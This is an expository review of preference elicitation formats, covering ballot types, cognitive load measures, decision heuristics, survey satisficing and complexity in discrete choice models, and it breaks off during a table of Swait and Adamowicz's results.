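# Cognitive load, answer quality and hybrid formats for eliciting preferences

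## What does a preference format ask of people, and what makes an answer good?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Elections, market research, patient surveys and participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money, all do this. Each uses a preference format, which is the kind of answer the ballot or survey accepts, such as a single mark, a set of ticks, a ranking or a score for each option. The format limits how much people can express and determines how hard they have to work. A city that asks residents to rank twenty projects could learn far more than one that asks for a single favourite, provided the residents work out where all twenty belong. If they tire after the fifth and rank the rest arbitrarily, most of the extra data is worthless.

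It is still debated whether demanding formats are worth the extra effort. According to *Quadratic voting in the wild*, ranking questions and conjoint studies (surveys in which people choose between bundles of features) have made more work for designers and respondents without compelling evidence that the answers are more reliable. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) had 180 students in Zurich try six formats on the same list of projects. The students preferred the more expressive formats, rankings and points, to plain approval. These findings are compatible, since people may like a format and still use it badly.

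### The basic formats

Imagine a resident with settled preferences over five projects, in a city with €100,000 to spend.

| Project | Worth to her (out of 100) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Library extension | 40 | €80,000 |
| Playground | 25 | €30,000 |
| Bike lane | 20 | €35,000 |
| Street trees | 10 | €10,000 |
| Bus shelter | 5 | €20,000 |

On a single-choice ballot, she marks one project, the library. On a k-approval ballot, she may mark up to k projects, all of which count equally. If k is two, she marks the library and the playground, but the ballot doesn't show that she wants the library much more. Cities set very different limits. *Input formats*, a guide from the Method of Equal Shares project, lists three marks in Rome and fifteen in Warsaw's district votes. The project promotes a proportional way of counting such votes.

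Free approval removes the limit, so the voter has to decide where approval ends. The Zurich students marked 10.6 of 24 projects on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7, which suggests that they drew the line in quite different places. Rey and Maly (2023) point out in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* that an unmarked project is also ambiguous, because the voter may oppose it or simply not care. Threshold approval sets the line in advance by asking the voter to mark every project worth at least a stated amount to her. At a threshold of 20 points, the resident marks the library, the playground and the bike lane. But she needs to have the numbers in mind before she can answer, and all voters have to measure on the same scale.

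A ranking lists the projects in order: library, playground, bike lane, trees, shelter. In a rating, she gives each project its own score on a fixed scale. From 0 to 5 she might write 5, 3, 3, 1, 1 if she tries to keep the proportions, or 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 if she only cares about the order. When dividing points, she shares out a fixed total, and with 100 points she can copy her values directly onto the ballot. Real ballots tend to offer fewer points; Strasbourg gave its voters five. In a pairwise comparison, she sees two options and picks the better one. Five projects make ten pairs, and a survey may include all of them or only a few.

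Knapsack voting, which Madrid and Barcelona use, lets her pick any set of projects whose total cost fits the budget. If she picks the library, the budget has room for only the trees or the shelter as well, so the set is worth 50 points at most. The other four projects together cost €95,000 and are worth 60, so her best vote leaves out the library, her favourite project. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) tested six formats in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*. One of them, ranking by value for money, also changes her order, putting the trees first and the library fourth, even though her preferences are the same in every format.

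Rankings and pairwise comparisons yield ordinal information, meaning only the order of the options. For example, a ranking would not show that a neighbour values the library at 90 points and the other four options at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Ratings and points are cardinal, because they also show how strong the preferences are.

### How much an answer could convey

One way to compare formats is to count the possible answers each allows. If there are N possible answers, one answer can carry at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the information in a yes-or-no reply when both replies are equally likely. The counts for ten options are below.

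| Format | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 10 | 3.3 |
| Exactly five approvals | 252 | 8.0 |
| Free approval | 1,024 | 10.0 |
| Ranking of the top five | 30,240 | 14.9 |
| Full ranking | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| A rating from 0 to 5 for each | 60,466,176 | 25.8 |
| Dividing 100 whole points | about 4.26 trillion | 42.0 |

The approval figure is the number of ways to pick five things from ten. The ranking figure is 10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1. The last row is the number of ways to share 100 identical points among ten projects, which is the binomial coefficient "109 choose 9". Knapsack and threshold ballots cannot exceed the 10 bits of free approval, because they also produce a set of ticks. Comparing ten options in pairs takes 45 comparisons, which can carry up to 45 bits. But a person who has no ties and never contradicts herself can produce only as many patterns of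 answers as there are rankings, so more than half of that capacity is available only to people who contradict themselves.

All of these figures are capacities, which a format reaches only if every answer is equally likely and the respondent means all of it. Suppose a voter knows her first and second choices among ten and has no view on the rest. Her opinion is one of 90 possibilities, or 6.5 bits. If the ballot requires a full ranking and she fills the other eight places at random, the remaining 15.3 bits are noise, and the people counting the ballot can't tell which places she filled at random.

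Random filling tends to cancel out over many voters, but filling from the top of the list favours the same projects on every ballot. In *Organize, Then Vote*, a laboratory study by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), one participant said that medical research would have received a lot more had it been the first topic on the screen. Even careful voters can leave some of a format's capacity unused. Someone who divides 100 points among ten projects in round tens has 92,378 possible answers, or 16.5 bits, which is less than a full ranking provides.

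### Complexity, load and burden

People call a ballot "hard" for several different reasons. Task complexity describes the question itself, in terms of how many options it has, how many attributes each option has, and how sharply those attributes trade off. Cognitive load is the demand the task places on a person's working memory and attention while they answer. Respondent burden is the total time, effort and frustration the person experiences.

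The idea of cognitive load comes from education. John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s, and Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, review the two decades of research up to that date. The theory's central claim is that learning suffers once a task exceeds the capacity of working memory. It separates intrinsic load, which comes from the material, from extraneous load, which comes from the way someone has presented it. (A third kind, tied to the work of learning itself, matters less for a ballot.)

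The distinction applies fairly well to voting. Choosing between a playground and a bike lane involves intrinsic load, while working out the instructions adds extraneous load, and ballots can add a lot of it. In the usability tests for the Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design for PR* (2026), an approval ballot told voters to mark everyone they approved of and also said that the contest would elect three. Participants often mistook the number of seats for the number of marks allowed, and one woman worried that a fourth mark would disqualify her ballot. If a voter stops at three for that reason, the number of marks reflects how they understood the rules rather than how many candidates they approve of.

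Complexity, load and burden need not rise together. Filling a knapsack ballot with cheap projects takes many ticks, which the Method of Equal Shares guide lists as a drawback, though each tick may be easy. Choosing between two hospital sites takes one tick but may require a great deal of thought. The same kind of judgement can also impose different loads. Goel and colleagues, who proposed knapsack voting, found that value-for-money comparisons imposed less load than the alternatives, whereas Fairstein and colleagues found value-for-money ballots the slowest of all. The results probably differ because the earlier study asked people to compare projects two at a time, while the later one asked them to rank all ten or twenty.

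### Measuring the cost to the respondent

Response time is the easiest measure to collect. Fairstein and colleagues recorded how long about 1,800 paid online participants took to learn a format, pass a quiz on it and vote. *Simple Surveys* (2019) uses answering time as a rough proxy for load when comparing ratings with pairwise comparisons. Its respondents had a reason to hurry, because finishing freed them for other paid tasks. Their times are easier to interpret as a result, since few of them probably took longer than they needed, but they are a poor guide to a real vote, in which a resident may spend an evening reading the leaflet.

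Without such pressure, a long response time can mean confusion or care. Cheng and colleagues had participants fill in a quadratic survey, in which n votes for an option use up n² credits from a fixed stock. Half of the participants used an interface that first had them sort the options into rough groups, and that half spent six to seven seconds longer on each option than the rest. Cheng and colleagues relied on interviews to interpret the extra time as deeper thought, and conceded that other research links longer times with fatigue. The timing data alone could not have settled the question, especially as some of the extra time went into the sorting itself.

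The alternative is to ask people. The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland presented in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* and which researchers first used on pilots. After the task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also go through all 15 pairs of these scales and pick the one in each pair that matters more to workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight in the average. This weighting step is itself a small pairwise-comparison survey, and most users have decided that it is not worth the burden. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes the unweighted version as common practice. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) looked at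 29 studies that compared the two versions. Some found the unweighted version more sensitive, some less sensitive and some equally sensitive, and Hart concluded that it seems researchers can use either.

Hart considered the index reliable at detecting changes that experimenters make to a task, but she listed many cautions. Ratings may not match performance, since people can do well on a task while finding the workload unacceptable. A hard task just before can affect the rating of the next one. There is also no agreed "redline", a score above which the workload is too high, so a score of 45 does not by itself show that a ballot is too demanding.

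Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (HCI is human–computer interaction). They cite a count of 68 definitions of mental workload in the literature, and two groups of people who scored 12.0 and 14.8 while only waiting. In their own experiment, they found little evidence that the index agrees with a rival questionnaire. They also object to treating workload and cognitive load as the same thing. That objection seems right for ballots, because two of the six NASA-TLX scales are physical demand and frustration, so the score is closer to respondent burden than to the load on working memory.

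In Cheng and colleagues' quadratic survey, people who used a plain text interface gave a median score of 39.0 with 6 options and 33.9 with 24. This is weak evidence that 24 options are easier. Each group had ten people and the scores had a standard deviation of about 18, so the difference could well be chance. Each participant also saw only one version, and so had no shorter or longer survey to compare it with.

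Dropout, the share of people who give up, has the advantage of measuring what people do. It is also what organisers of real votes fear most. Aziz and Shah (2020), in *Participatory Budgeting*, warn that ranking as many as 20 projects can be tiresome enough to reduce the number of voters or lead to poor choices. But the usual count leaves out people who saw the ballot and never started, and it doesn't distinguish people who gave up because of the format from people who lost interest in the topic. Dropout also distorts every other measure. If the least patient people quit, the remaining answers look more careful than if everyone had finished. Laboratory and paid online studies hide this problem because their participants are paid at the end.

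### Measuring the quality of the answer

Decision quality is how well an answer reflects the person's preferences, which nobody can observe directly, so every test of quality has to be indirect. Rey and Maly insist that researchers distinguish ballots from preferences, because voters may answer strategically and even honest voters may be unable to express what they want in the required form. A deeper difficulty is that people, unlike the imaginary resident with her settled values, often construct their preferences while answering. Of the 40 participants whom Cheng and colleagues analysed, 39 named this as a source of mental demand. People who do this may have no earlier preference for the ballot to match.

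The simplest test of answer quality is to ask the same question twice and count matching answers. But a respondent who always ticks the first box passes this test, and one who has reconsidered between the two askings fails it. Raw repeat rates also can't be compared across formats, because formats with fewer possible answers produce more matches by chance. Two random single choices among ten options match one time in ten, while two random sets of five from the same ten match one time in 252.

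A second test is whether answers are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In pairwise comparisons, a violation shows that at least one answer is wrong or that the person's preference changed along the way. A ranking ballot makes violations impossible, so even someone who ranks ten projects in the order they appear on the page passes the test.

Researchers can also check attention by offering a choice in which one option is clearly better. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), participants first state their ideal budget and then choose between pairs of alternatives. In one pair, an option is identical to the ideal, which appears on the screen just above. Of the participants who failed the study's attention checks, about 45% failed that one. Such a check catches people who are not reading, but it shows very little about whether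 those who pass can weigh one imperfect budget against another, which was the purpose of the study.

Fairstein and colleagues tested people's memory by asking simple questions about the vote they had just cast. On average, about 58 of the 75 people in each group passed. Recall did not consistently match ease ratings or voting times. Voters who divided 100 points rated the format fairly easy, yet took a long time and did worst on recall. Voters who ranked by value for money found their format hardest and took the longest, but recalled their votes well, possibly because they had spent so long on them. A single "ease of use" score would have hidden these differences. The memory check is itself biased, though, since point totals may be harder to remember than five ticks, however carefully the voter chose them.

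Self-ratings of expressiveness have a similar weakness. Participants in that study rated k-approval as capturing their preferences best, but each had used only one format. A points vote also contains more information, since a k-approval vote can be worked out from it but not the reverse. The Zurich students, who had used six formats, gave the highest ratings to ranking five projects and distributing ten points. However, Yang and colleagues presented the formats to everyone in the same order, so the students had more practice by the time they reached the later ones.

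Another approach is to check a ballot against a different report from the same person, for instance whether her five ticks went to the five projects to which she gives the most points. This treats the points as the standard, but points were the answers people remembered worst. *Simple Surveys* avoids the need for stated values by using each type of answer to predict comparisons that the person had not yet made. The lowest error was 15%, for 100-point ratings of how funny animal GIFs are. However, answers that reflect a consistent bias can predict these comparisons as well as answers that reflect a consistent taste.

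The last test of a format is whether people's answers lead the group to choose things that are good for them, even if individual ballots are untidy. Theorists study the worst case through distortion, the ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total welfare of what the voting rule selects. Experimenters have to estimate welfare from the votes. Fairstein and colleagues took points at face value, counted each approval as 1, and turned a ranking into scores that fall by one with each place. Under that scheme, the resident's values of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 become 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 on a ranking ballot, so the library's 15-point lead over the playground and the trees' 5-point lead over the bus shelter both become 1 point. A gap in measured welfare between two formats may therefore come as much from the conversion as from how people voted.

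## How do people decide when a question demands too much?

Economic theory traditionally assumes that people can put a value on every possible outcome, compare them consistently and work out which option leads to the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence of anyone making these calculations in a choice of any complexity. He treated limited mental capacity as one of the constraints on a choice, much as an animal's running speed limits what it can do. The idea that people try to choose sensibly with the information and computing power they actually have became known as bounded rationality.

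Simon suggested that people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and stop looking once they find a satisfactory one. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 and take the first offer above that. Any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. A ballot shows all the options together, so that reason doesn't apply, but stopping at a satisfactory option still saves effort. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking only for moves that led to clearly won games. A sequence of sixteen moves allowed roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, and he had to examine fewer than 100 of them.

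### Four rules and what they cost

Psychologists have since described many such shortcuts, or heuristics, which save effort by ignoring some of the available information. Suppose a city asks a resident to choose one of four sites for a playground. She scores each site out of 10 on three attributes, and the weights show how much each attribute matters to her.

| Site | Closeness (weight 5) | Equipment (weight 3) | Shade (weight 2) | Weighted total |
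|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 2 | 3 | 57 |
| East | 8 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| South | 4 | 8 | 9 | 62 |
| West | 6 | 5 | 5 | 55 |

With the weighted additive rule, she multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and picks East. Because this rule uses all the information and lets a strength make up for a weakness, researchers usually treat it as the benchmark. With take-the-best, she looks only at closeness, the attribute that matters most, and picks North. She would go on to equipment only if two sites tied on closeness.

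With tallying, she ignores the weights and counts how many attributes each site wins, which gives South. Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, starts with the most important attribute and removes every option that falls below some minimum, then does the same with the next attribute. If her minimum is 5 for every attribute, South fails on closeness, then North on equipment and East on shade. That leaves West, which has the lowest weighted total. So four people with identical values could cast four different votes, even if each applied a rule correctly.

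The rules also differ greatly in the work they require. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, measured this by breaking each rule into small mental steps, such as reading a score or adding two numbers. For four options with six attributes each, the weighted additive rule takes 24 reads, 24 multiplications, 20 additions and 3 comparisons, or 71 steps. Take-the-best needs 4 reads and 3 comparisons, or 7 steps. Both totals assume the person already knows the weights. If she has to look up a weight before every multiplication, as Bettman and colleagues required, the weighted additive rule takes 95 steps. If she first has to find the heaviest weight, take-the-best takes 18.

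To check that the steps correspond to real effort, Bettman and colleagues trained seven adults in six rules and had them choose between job candidates 20 times with each rule. The computer hid each score in a box until the participant moved the mouse over it, and buzzed if they opened the boxes in the wrong order. A weighted count of the steps accounted for 84% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for the number of reads alone. A multiplication took about 2.2 seconds, an addition 0.8 and a comparison almost no time. With four candidates and four attributes, people needed 77.5 seconds on average for the weighted additive rule and 26.9 for take-the-best (which Bettman and colleagues call the lexicographic rule).

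The participants made errors on 12% of the trials, and the weighted additive rule and elimination by aspects accounted for well over half of those errors. The weighted additive rule is therefore a useful benchmark only if people can carry it out. The experiment also supplied the weights, which made the task easier than most ballots, where a voter has to decide for herself how much shade matters compared with closeness. With take-the-best, she avoids most of that work too, because she only needs to know which attribute comes first.

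### When shortcuts stay accurate

The same three researchers proposed that people choose a strategy by trading effort against accuracy. This is sensible only if some shortcuts are nearly as accurate as the full calculation. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) used simulations to find out which shortcuts are that accurate, and when. They ran ten rules on thousands of randomly generated problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes.

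Their accuracy score is 1 if a rule does as well as the weighted additive rule and 0 if it does as well as picking at random. On the playground table, take-the-best would score −0.45, because it picks North, whose 57 points are below the four sites' average of 60.75. It scored far higher across many problems.

| Rule | Steps | Similar weights | Unequal weights | Similar weights, 50-step limit | Unequal weights, 50-step limit |
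|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Adding unweighted scores | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Take-the-best | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | about 87 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Elimination, then weighted additive | about 105 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| First option to pass every minimum | 49 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

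When one attribute matters much more than the rest, take-the-best gets 90% of the available improvement over chance with less than 40% of the work. When the attributes matter about equally, it does much worse, and adding up the unweighted scores (a close relative of tallying) is the better shortcut. Simon's rule of stopping at the first acceptable option takes little work but does badly in both cases.

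Those scores come from problems that could include dominated options, which are no better than some other option on any attribute and worse on at least one. When Payne and colleagues removed them, adding unweighted scores fell from 0.89 to 0.41 when the weights were similar, while take-the-best hardly changed. Organisers of a vote often do something similar by screening out weak proposals. The shorter list looks easier, but screening probably also removes many of the cases in which a rough count would have been good enough.

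The last two columns show the results when Payne and colleagues limited each rule to 50 steps. The weighted additive rule evaluates each option fully before starting the next, so it may run out of steps before it reaches the last ones. Elimination by aspects checks every option early on and loses much less accuracy. A person in a hurry can therefore do better with a cruder rule, even if she cares only about accuracy.

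Payne and colleagues then tested whether real people adapt in this way. Participants chose between four gambles, each with four possible payoffs, and the probabilities of the payoffs served as the weights. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, people spent about 42% of their viewing time on the most important attribute instead of 33%. This suggests that they cared about accuracy, because take-the-best is more accurate when the weights are unequal but takes no less effort.

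A 15-second limit on choices that normally took about 50 seconds made people open fewer than half as many boxes. In the first half of the session, their accuracy was 0.33, compared with 0.63 for people without a limit. In the second half, their accuracy rose to 0.63, slightly above the 0.61 of people without a limit. In a follow-up with a 25-second limit, people also improved greatly with practice. These results suggest that people can adapt to time limits, but a resident who votes on the city budget once a year doesn't get that kind of practice.

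### What people do with political choices

Survey researchers can rarely watch people open boxes, so they have to infer the strategy from the answers. Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, did this for a survey in which people made a series of choices between product descriptions. Their model let each person's apparent priorities change from one question to the next. The answers moved towards simpler rules as the options became harder to separate and as the questions accumulated. (Complexity also makes answers noisier, and long surveys can tire people, so not every change in the answers means a change of rule.)

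Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, give a much more detailed, person-by-person picture. In their two online experiments, 3,762 American adults chose between pairs of immigrants to admit, candidates in a Senate primary and climate policy packages, making 30 choices in each domain. Each description had six attributes with two possible levels each. For example, a candidate could be in their fifties or their seventies.

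For each person and domain, a statistical model jointly estimated which attributes the person cared about, which levels they preferred, and how likely they were to be using the weighted additive rule, tallying, take-the-best or guessing. In the first experiment, 960 people saw pairs that differed on every attribute. The model classed 68% of them as using a heuristic, mostly take-the-best (53.7%), and 29.8% as using the weighted additive rule. Another 1,004 people saw pairs that matched on one to three of the six attributes. The model classed 57.9% of this group as using a heuristic, again mostly take-the-best (44.6%), and 39.9% as using the weighted additive rule.

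The effort and accuracy framework predicts a change in this direction. If two candidates are the same age, someone who cares most about age has to look at another attribute, and sometimes at two or three more. The shortcut then saves less effort, although it was still the most common strategy.

Most people's best-fitting strategy differed in at least one of the three domains (66.6% without ties, 76.2% with ties). Demographic traits did little to predict who would use take-the-best. Older people were somewhat more likely to use it, but the effect was small and remained significant after correction for multiple tests in only 2 of 12 cases. Banavar and Bansak randomised the order of the domains and found no systematic increase in take-the-best or guessing in the last block, so tiredness doesn't seem to explain the changes in strategy.

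In the second experiment, 911 people only made choices, while 887 also rated each profile from 1 to 7 before choosing. The ratings made take-the-best less common in all three domains. Some people appeared to switch to strategies that use all the attributes, while others appeared to start guessing. The evidence for the fall in take-the-best is strong, but neither increase was statistically consistent across the domains. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for designers of richer formats, because the same extra question makes some respondents more thorough and leads others to guess.

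Heuristics also affect how to read the averages. Surveys on immigration regularly find that people prefer refugees to economic migrants and skilled migrants to unskilled ones. Banavar and Bansak's results suggest that these averages mainly combine two groups, one deciding on compassion and the other on skills, rather than describing a typical respondent who balances compassion against economic benefit. When they asked people directly how much weight they gave each attribute, the answers did not show such a sharp split. Either people aren't good at describing their own weights, which would be a problem for ballots that ask for them, or the model exaggerates how lopsided the weights are.

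### Can choices reveal the rule behind them?

The second possibility matters because two people can reach identical choices in different ways. Suppose someone gives age a weight of 6 and each of the other five attributes a weight of 1. If two candidates differ on everything, she chooses the one with the preferred age, by 6 to 5, even if the other is better on all five remaining attributes. She may weigh every attribute conscientiously, but her choices between such candidates are the same as those of someone who looks only at age.

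When both candidates are the same age, her choice can reveal which rule she uses, because she adds up the other attributes, while someone using take-the-best goes to the second most important one. But with weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, every weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, so the two rules agree on every possible pair and extra choices wouldn't tell them apart.

In simulations, Banavar and Bansak's model classified artificial respondents with very unequal weights as using take-the-best. It also classified most random guessers as talliers, so there was probably more guessing in the experiments than the model estimated. Even with more balanced weights and no random errors, it correctly classified only 69% of weighted additive respondents when there were ties, compared with 93% when there were none. The 57.9% should therefore be read as the share of people whose choices a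 heuristic describes best. The share who were using one is probably lower.

Response times give some independent evidence. People classed as using the weighted additive rule took longest, followed by talliers, then take-the-best users, then guessers. Ties slowed down only the take-the-best group, which makes sense because only their procedure changes when there is a tie. That group's response times also showed no clear sign of two peaks, one fast and one slow, which should have appeared if many of its members were really weighing all six attributes.

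Banavar and Bansak also considered whether ties had only moved some misclassified people out of the take-the-best group. If so, response times should have changed in the groups those people joined, but the other groups' times stayed about the same. This is good evidence that many people take the shortcut. It is weaker evidence of how many do, since people also tend to decide quickly when one option is far ahead. Someone with very unequal weights might look at everything and still answer fast.

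For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. If age really outweighs everything else for a voter, take-the-best gives her the right candidate with very little work. But if her weights are closer together than her choices imply, an analyst will conclude that she doesn't care about attributes she didn't look at.

### Satisficing in surveys

People who take a shortcut are still trying to choose well, but in the early 1990s the survey researcher Jon Krosnick described respondents who may not be. He borrowed Simon's term "satisficing" to describe people who give an acceptable answer instead of the best one they could. To answer a question properly, people have to understand it, search their memory, combine what comes to mind into a judgement and report the result. In weak satisficing, they go through these stages carelessly, perhaps settling on the first answer that seems reasonable. In strong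 satisficing, they skip the search and the judgement. They might agree with whatever the question asserts, endorse the status quo, give every item the same rating or say they don't know.

Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when the question is hard, the respondent finds such thinking difficult, or motivation is low. The meaning of the word has shifted from Simon's use, in which a house seller wants a decent price, to Krosnick's, in which a respondent may only want to finish the questionnaire.

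The damage can go beyond random error. *Satisficing*, a methodological report for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, found that the behaviour can dramatically distort conclusions from correlations. For example, if some people rate every project 4 and others rate every project 2, support for the library will appear correlated with support for the bike lane, even if the two are unrelated among people who thought about the question.

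Banavar and Bansak doubt that satisficing explains their results, because a habitual satisficer should have used take-the-best in all three domains. That argument rules out laziness as a fixed trait, but it is weaker against Krosnick's theory, in which motivation depends on the topic, so someone might think hard about immigration and not at all about climate policy. Banavar and Bansak asked people how interesting, important and complicated they found each domain and how well informed they were, but only one of the resulting tests remained significant after correction, so the data don't settle whether satisficing varies by topic.

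### Preferences that people make on the spot

So far, the resident choosing a playground has had firm scores and weights, but nearly all of Cheng and colleagues' participants were still working out their preferences as they answered. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, attribute this to people's limited processing capacity and argue that the strategy people use to construct a preference depends on the task. If so, the format of a question can influence the preference it is meant to elicit.

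In a classic experiment from the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each one, put a higher price on the riskier bet. One common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prizes when setting a price and on the chance of winning when choosing. Whatever the cause, their order of preference depended on whether they chose between the bets or priced them. A ballot that asks people to approve projects and one that asks them to divide points among projects could produce a similar conflict, and it would be hard to say which ballot was wrong.

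People don't construct all their preferences while answering. A resident who uses a wheelchair knows before she votes that she wants ramps. Construction probably matters most for unfamiliar options and for trade-offs that people have never had to make, both of which are common in participatory budgeting. If people form their weights during the task, the weighted additive benchmark can't recover their true preferences any better than take-the-best can. It can only make sure that they consider everything before they commit.

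### What people will pay to avoid complexity

Economists have recently begun to measure how much people dislike complex tasks. In experiments that Ryan Oprea published in 2020, participants typed letters according to rules, some of which required them to keep track of much more than others. Gill and Qiao (2026), in *Choosing Complexity*, explain that Oprea measured complexity in three ways: how much people would pay to type the same letter repeatedly instead, how many mistakes they made and how long they took. The payment is the most useful measure for ballot designers because it puts the unpleasantness of the task on the same scale as its rewards. Most voters aren't paid to vote carefully, so they can avoid a complex ballot only by taking a shortcut or giving up.

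But people sometimes choose tasks that are too complex for them. Gill and Qiao adapted Oprea's tasks and let 307 students choose between a simpler one and a more complex one that paid more for success. About 75% of the decisions were optimal given the student's estimated chance of success. In every mistake, the student chose a task that was too complex, and overconfident students were more likely to choose the complex task. The Zurich students who preferred rankings and points to plain approval may likewise have overrated how well they could use them. Voters allowed to pick their own format may also choose one that is too complex, although the money at stake in the experiment probably made the complex task more tempting than a longer ballot would be.

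Bronnikov and Tsakas (2025) prove in *A robust measure of complexity* that effort does not necessarily increase with complexity. In their model, a person guesses which of two things is true and can first put effort into studying the question. One task is more complex than another if she is less likely to get it right at every level of reward. They show that for any task she would choose to study, there is a more complex one on which she spends less effort at every level of reward.

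An example with the cost function from their figures shows how this can happen. On the first task, the person starts at 50–50 and studies until she is 80% sure, which takes 0.90 units of effort. On the second, learning takes 10% more effort, but she starts out 70% sure. She stops at 77%, after only 0.38 units. She is right less often, and she does less work because she had less left to learn. If the reward is so large that she studies both tasks until she is certain, the second still takes less effort, at 2.31 units against 2.50. (The example assumes that she cares enough about being right to study the first task to 70% even without a reward.) In the introduction to their draft, Bronnikov and Tsakas attribute the result to greater initial uncertainty, but under their cost formula it requires a better starting guess, as in this example.

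Making the first task harder without changing the starting point would have a different effect. With a modest reward, she might give up sooner and put in less effort. With a large enough reward, she would again study the task until she was certain, which would take more effort than before.

The theorem applies to questions with right answers, such as which of two sites would attract more children, and answering these is only part of what a voter does. A short voting time on such a question is hard to interpret. The question may have been easy, or the voter may have started with a hunch and decided it was not worth checking.

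## How does the complexity of a single question change the answers?

Because response times are hard to interpret, most research on complex questions looks at how predictable people's choices are. Much of it uses discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ on a shared list of attributes. For example, a resident might choose between a playground 300 metres away that costs €30,000 and one 900 metres away that costs €20,000, then face a new pair with different distances and costs. Researchers vary the attributes deliberately so they can work out how much each one matters from the choices people make. According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, the method originated in transport and market research in the early 1980s and has since become popular for valuing environmental goods.

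### The scale parameter

The usual analysis assumes that each option has a systematic value to the person, V, and that a random error is added to it. The error covers everything the researcher can't explain, including slips, guesses and passing moods. She chooses the option with the higher total. With a convenient assumption about the shape of the errors, this gives the logit model, in which the probability that she chooses A over B is

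P(A) = exp(μV_A) / [exp(μV_A) + exp(μV_B)]

Here μ is the scale parameter. When it is large, the respondent nearly always picks the option with the higher V, and when it is zero, she picks at random. The error variance is proportional to 1/μ², so halving μ quadruples the variance.

Suppose A is worth one unit more to a respondent than B. If the scale (μ) is 1, she picks A 73% of the time. If her choices are noisier and the scale is 0.5, she picks it 62% of the time. The statistical information that one answer gives about a preference weight is proportional to μ² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that she picks A. This is 0.197 at a scale of 1 and 0.059 at a scale of 0.5, so a researcher would need over three times as many of the noisier answers to estimate the weight equally well. A researcher can therefore learn less about each attribute from a question that covers more of them,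 if the added attributes make people's answers noisier.

Researchers cannot observe the scale separately from the weights. Doubling every weight and halving the scale gives the same predictions, so a group whose choices respond weakly to cost may be careless or may not mind the cost. Researchers can get around this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a survey, since tastes should then be about the same in every group.

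Ratios of weights don't have this problem, because the scale cancels out. Willingness to pay for a shorter walk, for instance, is the weight on distance divided by the weight on cost. This ratio should stay the same if complexity only adds noise, but it will change if complexity makes people stop looking at the cost.

### Ten data sets and a curve

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, used the scale parameter to test whether complexity makes choices noisier. They measured complexity by entropy, which is

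H = −Σ Q ln Q

where Q is the probability of choosing each option according to an ordinary logit model with a scale of 1. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to win and highest when all the options are equally attractive. With two options it is 0.20 if the odds are 95 to 5, 0.58 if they are 73 to 27, and 0.69 if they are even. The maximum with J options is ln J, so it also rises with the number of options.

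They then let the scale depend on entropy:

μ = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

If θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero, the scale is always 1 and complexity has no effect. The squared term allows the effect to change direction.

Swait and Adamowicz estimated this model on ten data sets, four of them from real choices and six from surveys. They rejected a constant scale in eight. The table gives the pattern for those eight and the entropy, −θ₁/(2θ₂), at which the fitted scale is lowest.

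| Choice | Source | Options | Attributes | Lowest scale at H = | Consistency as entropy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | Real | 3 | 4 | 0.39 | Rises |
| Travel to work, São Paulo | Real | 7 | 3 | 0.91 | Falls, then rises |
| Couriers | Real | 9 | 9 | 0.66 | Falls, then rises |
| Apartments | Survey | 3 | 5 | 0.31 | Falls, then rises |
| Moose hunting sites | Survey | 3 | 7 | 0.35 | Rises |
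| Orange juice | Survey | 4 | 5 | 0.54 | Falls, then rises |
| Campsites, Atlantic | Survey | 6 | 15 | 0.39 | Rises |
| Campsites, West | Survey | 6 | 15 | 0.46 | Rises |

(The last column describes only the range of entropy in each data set, which is why consistency can rise throughout even though the fitted curve has a low point.)

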